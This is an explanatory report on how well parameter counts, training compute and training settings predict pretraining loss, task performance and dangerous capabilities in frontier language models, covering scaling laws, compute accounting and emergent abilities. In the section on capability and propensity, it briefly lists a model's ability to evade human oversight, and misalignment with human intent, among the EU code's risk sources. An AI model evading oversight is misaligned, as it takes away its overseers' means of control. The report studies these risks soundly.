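# How well parameter counts and training settings predict dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models

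## What is disclosed, and what counts as a dangerous capability

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually a large language model that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with tools. Its developer can describe it by its number of parameters, the amount of data it learned from, the amount of computation used to train it, and the training settings. Developers often keep some of this information private. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that developers rarely report even training compute.

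Parameter counts and training settings interest people who worry about severe harm from AI because they are available early. A developer knows a model's planned size before training starts, whereas testers need a finished model, time and specialist knowledge to find out whether it can help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. If size and settings predicted the results of those tests, regulators would have an early warning that took little effort to get. For that to work, size and settings must predict how well the model learns to predict text, which must predict its performance on useful tasks, and that general performance must then predict the hazardous abilities in particular.

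According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the European Union's AI Act, regulators can consider a model's parameter count, dataset size and training compute when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. They presume that it does if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Companies use these figures too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its largest model by extrapolating from small training runs.

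### The reported figures

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The architecture is the way the parameters fit together (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Some architectures use every parameter to process each piece of input, while others use only a fraction. For the latter, the developer may report both total parameters and active parameters, which are those used for each piece of input.

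The amount of training data is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words. The average length of a token depends on how the developer splits the text. Meta's Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same number of tokens covers about a quarter more text.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People sometimes confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about 200,000 A100s running at full speed for a week.

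Training settings, or hyperparameters, are values that the developer chooses and the model does not learn. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. The batch size is the amount of data the model processes for each update. Architecture settings include the number of layers, or successive stages of processing, and the width, which is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the layers. A setting can also vary during training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) raised the learning rate of its V3 model from zero to 2.2 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 updates, held it there for 10 trillion tokens, and then lowered it in stages to 7.3 × 10^-6.

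Nearly all of these figures describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world during this stage, which has traditionally used most of the computation. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pre-training. The developer typically fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then trains it further on human preferences or on tasks with checkable results. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of this, and added tool use and safety measures at the same stage. Post-training can take a tiny fraction of the total computing time. For DeepSeek's V3, it took 5,000 of the reported 2.788 million processor-hours, or under 0.2 per cent. Later models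 have used a larger share of their computing for post-training.

### From parameters and tokens to compute

A short formula connects the figures. Write N for the number of active parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute in FLOP. Then

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The derivation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the model multiplies each of its N active parameters by some value and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Together they take about 6N operations per token, so a training run on D tokens takes about 6ND.

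Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

So the model with two-thirds more parameters took less than a tenth of the compute. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind the current frontier, but their developers published the inputs needed for this calculation.

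| Figure | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Layers | 126 | 61 |
| Width | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10^-5 | 2.2 × 10^-4 |
| Largest batch | 16 million tokens | about 63 million tokens |

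DeepSeek-V3 has a low active parameter count because it uses a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or "dense", model passes every token through the same large block of parameters in each layer. In all but its first three layers, DeepSeek-V3 replaces that block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Based on the dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the layer's experts hold 11.3 billion in total, but the nine that process a given token hold only 396 million. The single block in each of the three dense layers is exactly that size, so a token takes the same computation in either kind of layer, even though the expert layer holds nearly 29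 times as many parameters.

Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters as N, instead of its active parameter count, would give an estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 18 times too high and would rank the model above Llama. The mistake is easy to make with the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers, because the form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. It does, however, have a separate field for training compute.

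A parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model has had, because a small model can be trained on a very large number of tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The result is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the compute of DeepSeek-V3, which has about 84 times as many total parameters.

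The approximation leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues included this work in a fuller calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Researchers also disagree on which parameters belong in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables that turn tokens into numbers, whereas the 2022 study behind the Chinchilla model counted all parameters. This choice can matter a good deal in very small models, but it hardly matters at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, whose input table holds under 1 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

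Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at about 400 trillion operations per second each, and at that rate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days. DeepSeek's 2.664 million processor-hours of pretraining imply about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is in the same range. The two methods agree closely enough to leave little doubt about the size of either pretraining run.

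There is more doubt about what a compute figure should include. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from its R1 series of models into V3 during post-training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the reported cost of V3 leaves out the training of the R1 models. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned runs, because a narrow count encourages developers to move work into the categories it leaves out. Erben and colleagues would count the computation that goes directly into updating the released model's parameters, and would treat abandoned runs as general research. Casper and colleagues seem right about the incentive. For prediction, however, which rule developers follow probably matters less than whether they all follow the same one, and nothing currently guarantees that they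 do. Two published figures may therefore differ only because the developers counted differently.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or doing AI research without human direction. Most such abilities are ordinary skills that someone could misuse. Heim and Koessler give the example of automated hacking, where a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. This overlap is the main reason to expect model size to predict danger, since developers don't train danger as a separate skill. Capabilities also come in degrees, so whether a model has one always depends on the test and the pass mark.

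EU law uses slightly different terms. The European Commission ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model can stop meeting it when other models improve, even though it could still give the same help to someone making a weapon.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The EU's code of practice separates the two in its sources of risk. The law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight among the code's capabilities, and misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and discriminatory bias among its propensities. An observer can infer very little about propensity from a model's size and pretraining settings. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both as a pretrained model and as a post-trained assistant. The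 two versions have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, but only the assistant has been trained on which requests to refuse. A refusal therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability. Testers who want to measure capability have to get past the refusal, as does anyone who wants to misuse the model.

Risk depends not only on a model's capability but also on factors such as who can use it, what safeguards it has, how many people want to do harm and how well prepared their targets are. If one company offers a model only through a monitored service and another publishes the parameters of an equally capable model for anyone to download and modify, the two models pose different risks. The risk from a given model also changes over time. Erben and colleagues note that an ability that is alarming at first may become less so as society builds defences, some of which use AI.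 Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

The reported figures also describe a model, but people mostly use systems, which Casper and colleagues define as one or more models together with other software. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model and ChatGPT running on it as a system. Evaluators testing hacking ability may give the model a command line, a search tool and many attempts, none of which appears in its parameter count.

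### What "predict" can mean

The claim that compute predicts capability can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Ranking existing models by these figures assumes that the model with the larger figure will usually be more capable. Llama 3.1 405B has about 11 times the training compute and active parameters of DeepSeek-V3, but fewer total parameters. When DeepSeek gave both pretrained models the same tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of them, including a set of competition mathematics problems (61.6 against 49.0) and a programming test (65.2 against 54.9). Llama scored higher on some tests of reading comprehension. One pair cannot refute a general tendency, and DeepSeek was testing its own model, but the results show that a model trained with ten times the compute is not necessarily more capable when the models differ in design and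 data.

A forecast estimates a result for a model that nobody has trained yet, using only the model's planned figures and the results of earlier, usually smaller, models. It succeeds if the later measurement is close to the estimate. Meta forecast a model's score on a benchmark of school science questions using small runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and its older Llama 2 models. The forecast was slightly too low for the model, which used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of those small runs. Unlike an outside forecaster with two or three disclosed numbers, Meta controlled the data and the method throughout.

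Sorting means dividing models into tiers that carry different duties, with few models in the wrong tier. The two kinds of error count separately, because a threshold set too low burdens harmless models, while one set too high misses dangerous ones. A figure can rank models well over a wide range and still sort them badly, because distinguishing tiny models from enormous ones improves the ranking, while sorting depends on models close to the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would put Llama 3.1 405B in the upper tier and DeepSeek-V3 in the lower one, although DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. How much such errors matter depends on the duties attached to each tier. If the upper tier only means a closer look, a regulator can tolerate many false alarms and should worry mainly about dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

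## From model size and training settings to pretraining loss

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

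To forecast loss, developers train a series of small models on different amounts of data, record the final loss of each and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. They then extend the curve to a model that they can afford to train only once.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "ladder" of eight models with nearly the same proportions, ranging from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. In each experiment, the company trains several sizes on the same number of tokens per active parameter, then fits a curve relating loss to compute. It tests each new method or dataset at several sizes before adopting it, because the benefit often shrinks as compute grows.

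### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the loss formula

Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, as long as the other two factors weren't limiting performance. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers at the time did train very large models on modest amounts of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on 300 billion tokens each.

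Two years later, DeepMind researchers overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher was trained on about one.

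They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model does best when the decline ends as the training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so they measured the loss of shorter runs before the decline had finished. Those losses were higher than the same models would have reached on schedules of the right length, which made short runs look less effective than they were. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that attributes the disagreement to other choices instead, including which parameters to count and how to tune small models. On either account, methodological details misled the field about how large its models should be.

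Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, which limits how closely the model can match the patterns in the text. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. The exponents determine how quickly the returns diminish. Doubling N reduces A/N^α by about 21 per cent and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

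To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives these results:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
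| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data term is nearly five times its size term, so extra text could have lowered its loss far more than extra parameters could. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but its additional data lowers it by 0.088. The slight difference in compute hardly affects the result. With 1.2 trillion tokens, which would make the two models' training compute equal, Chinchilla's predicted loss would still be 1.94.

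Tests of the trained models supported this. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and had a lower perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles (7.16 against 7.75). Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included more of the test material. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, so its advantage did not come entirely from the balance of size and data. Still, ranking the two models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

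### The corrected constants

The constants in the formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240. They got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

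Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors in the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the original paper's narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

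The correction resolved a contradiction in the Chinchilla paper. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the paper's two other methods gave about 20, and the researchers trained Chinchilla at 20. The refitted constants also give about 20. They put Gopher's loss at 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.97, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is about half what the original constants gave. The new constants are still uncertain, and the 2,085 in the data term has a standard error of 1,293.

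Small mistakes in counting parameters do less damage. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2 per cent from the counts implied by the models' dimensions. When they repeated the fit with each version, neither the constants nor the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter changed meaningfully. If every count is too high by the same percentage, a larger fitted A offsets the error. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every count distorts the fit more, because it changes small models' counts by a larger percentage than large models' counts and so bends the curve.

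Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to users. Microsoft AI trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter.

### What the settings add

The loss formula has no term for the learning rate, the batch size or any other setting, so it applies only to runs whose settings were reasonably good. The model learns little from each batch if the learning rate is too low, but if it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss can jump or never recover. A very large batch leaves fewer updates for the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also found noticeably worse losses when the schedule for lowering the learning rate was more than 25 per cent longer than the run.

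The model's shape matters less. Kaplan and colleagues compared models with the same number of parameters and found that one with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That difference is large enough to matter, but few developers would choose such an extreme shape, so the number of layers and their width add little to a forecast that already uses N.

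Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning it takes to fit a scaling law. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many randomly chosen combinations of settings, fitted a law to the best runs, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With only 4 combinations at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to fit it accurately. Small models were also much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

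If a token averages four characters, that margin of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 on the per-token scale used above, or five times the original formula's gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. So most random combinations of settings still gave a poor result at 134 million parameters, and careless tuning could easily hide the effect of size. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that larger models train well under a wider range of settings, but their largest model was more than a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

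Developers can't afford hundreds of trial runs at full size, so they tune small models and carry the settings over. One method, maximal update parameterization (μP), scales the starting values and learning rates of the model's parts according to its width, so that the best overall learning rate stays about the same as the model gets wider. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that μP's inventors tuned a model of about 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one of 6.7 billion, using about 7 per cent extra compute. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that later experiments confirmed the method works but found it sensitive to some features of the architecture.

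μP deals with larger models but not directly with longer training, as *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out. Searching for the best learning rate over 10 trillion tokens would be too expensive even with a small model. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) therefore finds the best rate on shorter runs and extrapolates it to longer ones. Its method leaves batch size out, partly because published rules for batch size contradict one another, and sets it to whatever makes the best use of the hardware. A developer that does the same will report a batch size that reflects its chips at least as much as its model.

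The other common method is to fit a formula to the best settings themselves. The best known is Step Law, which its authors derived from about 3,700 training runs:

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^-0.713 × D^0.307

best batch size, in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571.

Step Law was calibrated on models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters, where its settings gave a loss within 0.1 per cent of the best found by exhaustive search. Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times the size of the largest of those models. For Llama's size and amount of training data, Step Law gives a learning rate of 1.1 × 10^-4 and a batch of 20 million tokens. Meta used a peak learning rate of 8 × 10^-5 and a largest batch of 16 million tokens.

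Step Law does worse on DeepSeek-V3. It gives a learning rate 2.6 times the one DeepSeek used if N is active parameters, and a third of DeepSeek's rate if N is total parameters. It recommends a batch size less than a third of DeepSeek's largest. It also fails on very small models. Romanyukov and colleagues tested models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters and found that Step Law typically overestimated the best learning rate fourfold. The same type of formula fitted their results, but with different constants.

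These comparisons suggest that a competent developer's settings for a conventional dense model depend largely on N and D. If so, someone who knows N and D learns little more about the model's loss from the learning rate and batch size. An unusual value might indicate an unusual design or a badly run training job, but the developer would already know which from the loss.

Some choices that affect a training run would never appear on a list of settings. Marin, an open project that publishes the details of its training runs, reused the data and schedule of its 8-billion-parameter model for one with 32 billion. Most of this worked for the larger model, but after 70,000 updates the loss became unstable, and the team had to change the architecture to fix it. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also reports that the method of shuffling the training data caused a shift in the loss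 near the end of the run, which a different shuffling method removed.

### How well small experiments predict large runs

Marin has since carried out one of the clearest public tests of a loss forecast. *About Delphi* describes a series of models that Marin trained with a single recipe, which set the model size and training settings for each compute budget. Before training the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens, the team recorded a forecast of its final loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. Recording the forecast first meant that the team could not adjust the formula to fit the result.

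Percentage errors make loss forecasts look more accurate than they are, however, because most of the loss is unavoidable. With the refitted constants, Gopher's loss is 2.00, of which 1.82 would remain after any amount of training. An error of 1 per cent is 0.02, which is 11 per cent of the part that training can change and most of the 0.03 gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Marin's error of 0.2 per cent would be about 0.004 at that level, small enough to tell the two models apart.

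Other forecasts have been less precise by this standard. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses the 221 recovered Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the larger ones. The average error is 1.34 per cent with a power law and 0.79 per cent with a more flexible curve, even though the largest held-out model has only about four times as many parameters as the largest used in the fit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) attempts a harder forecast. It fits a law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicts models of up to 600 million, some of which were trained on the same text as many as 64 times. The typical error is about 8 per cent. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, and the error may be small enough for deciding whether to collect more data, but it would be far too large for ranking frontier models.

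Errors grow with distance because the fitted exponent is the slope of a line on a logarithmic scale, so a small error in the slope produces a larger error the further the line extends. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that this uncertainty widens even if the formula is exactly right. The unavoidable loss E adds to the error, because small models' losses are far above it and barely constrain its estimate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs at each size. The curves agreed closely over the sizes they had tested, but spread apart beyond them as the predictions came to depend mostly on the estimates of E. They concluded that laws fitted to small models can extrapolate to models about ten times larger, but that researchers should not choose between two designs by extending both curves much further.

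The curve can also change. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results, so predictions based on their smallest models differed from those based on their largest. If the data or training method changed partway through a series of increasingly large models, the small and large ones would no longer lie on the same curve. Marin kept both constant, which probably explains much of its accuracy. Its largest model took 10^23 FLOP, about 380 times less than Llama 3.1 405B, so the public evidence for this level of precision covers only models trained with far less compute than frontier models. Developers whose series include larger models may predict loss as accurately at higher compute, but outsiders can rarely check.

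### What an outsider can calculate

The Chinchilla formula predicts pretraining loss from N and D alone. With the original constants, it predicts a loss of 1.82 for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-V3, it predicts 1.88 if N is the active parameter count, which is higher than Llama's loss, and 1.81 if N is the total, which is slightly lower. The refitted constants raise all three figures by about 0.07 and leave their order the same. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models, so it can't show which count to use for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3's better test scores can't show this either, since better data or methods could also explain them.

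These figures estimate the loss a dense model of the same size would have reached if DeepMind had trained it with its 2022 data and methods, not the loss either company measured. To forecast the real loss, an outsider would need constants fitted to the developer's own runs, which companies seldom publish. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants had no fundamental meaning because they depended on the vocabulary and on how the text was split into tokens. The advice on balancing model size and data applies more widely. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on a different web dataset and on computer code, they again found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

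Even measured losses are hard to compare when models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models both have a loss of 2 nats per token, but one uses Llama 2's tokens, which average 3.17 characters, and the other uses Llama 3's, which average 3.94. The first has a loss of 0.91 bits per character and the second 0.73, so the second predicts the text considerably better. Researchers can correct for this by testing both models on the same passages and dividing each model's total loss by the length of the text in bytes.

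*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI developer Magic, compares the loss of several developers' base models on the same unseen mathematical reasoning text. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a loss of 0.678 bits per byte, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had 0.619. Magic estimated that its own recipe would need between 15 and 127 times less compute to match the four open models it tested. The exact multiples deserve some caution because Magic was evaluating its own product on text it had chosen. But even a 15-fold difference is much larger than the difference in compute between many models that a regulator might want to rank.

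A reported token count also may not show how much of the training text was repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their data, so their formula treats every token as new text. A developer that trains a model on the same trillion tokens four times can report four trillion, although a model generally learns less from repeated text than from new text. Unless the developer also discloses how often it repeated its data, an outsider will tend to predict too low a loss.

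Model size and the amount of training data therefore give a fairly good estimate of relative loss within one developer's family of models, when the type of data, architecture and methods stay the same. Between developers, loss measured on the same text would be much more informative than N, D and a full list of settings, but it would still be an incomplete guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues expect models with equal loss to have equal capabilities only when they learned from the same data, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse while average loss falls smoothly.

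## From pretraining loss to performance on tasks

A forecaster who knows a model's pretraining loss still has to work out what the model can do. Loss is an average over a great deal of text, so a single ability hardly affects it. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0005. That drop is several times smaller than the error in Marin's forecast, one of the most accurate on public record, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the model had learned arithmetic. Slightly better predictions of very common words could lower the average by more than that without adding any skill that a tester would look for.

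### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some model size, then rises well above chance. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but improved only at 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters). A forecast based on GPT-3 would therefore have placed LaMDA's improvement at about a fifth of the training compute it required.

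Training compute predicted performance more consistently than parameter count did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while the largest model in each family did much better. Those three models were trained with between 3.1 × 10^23 and 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, a range of less than a factor of two, but their parameter counts ranged from 70 billion to 280 billion.

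Performance on a task can also stay flat as models grow, then improve without warning. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design, then beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

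Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A common method, exact match, gives a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. As the loss on each token falls smoothly, p rises smoothly, but p^L stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

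The same arithmetic applies to any task made of steps that must all succeed:

| Accuracy per step | Average errors in 10 steps | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step completes the ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and the tester will probably conclude that the model has no ability.

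Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

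### Does the reply help a forecaster?

Someone who needs the whole task done usually wants the strict score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong even if a gentler metric gives it partial credit. In the table, a model whose success rate per step improves from 0.90 to 0.99 goes from nearly always failing the 50-step task to completing it more often than not. That change is just as large for the person using the model whichever metric is chosen.

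The reply does give forecasters something to measure before the jump, namely accuracy per step. If that accuracy rises smoothly among small models, a forecaster can extend the trend and calculate success on the whole task. The forecaster needs to know what the steps are and how many there are, and the calculation magnifies any error in the trend. A forecast of 0.98 per step implies 36 per cent success on 50 steps, but if the true figure is 0.97 or 0.99, success will be 22 or 61 per cent.

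The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false even for the digits of a sum, although the assumption reproduces the shape of the published curves. On longer tasks, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, while one that cannot do a required step will always fail, even if its average accuracy per step is high.

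Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned steadily more probability to the correct answers as their size increased, while their scores stayed close to chance. But the researchers pointed out that this didn't show at what size the scores would rise sharply. Scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category rather than produce a long answer.

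Other researchers have since reported jumps that persist under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet among the examples. It also objects to one of the statistics Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect jumps, which divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20 to 90. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, which changing the formula cannot settle. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but a sudden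 change in word length does not show that a model has suddenly gained a useful ability.

Strict scoring probably explains most of the early examples, but not all of them. For forecasting, it matters more that a small model's score can stay at zero or at chance while some underlying quantity improves. The practical problem is to find that quantity and extrapolate it far enough.

### When equal loss means equal ability

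Pretraining loss is the obvious candidate for predicting performance on tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same text, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. When they plotted score against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. On a general-knowledge quiz, the rank correlation between loss and score was -0.996.

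The result held fairly well outside their own models. Meta's original LLaMA models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, also followed a common curve on six tests, except for the largest model early in its training. If this is right, then within one developer's family of models, parameter and token counts help forecast ability only because they help forecast loss, and they add almost nothing once the developer has measured the loss.

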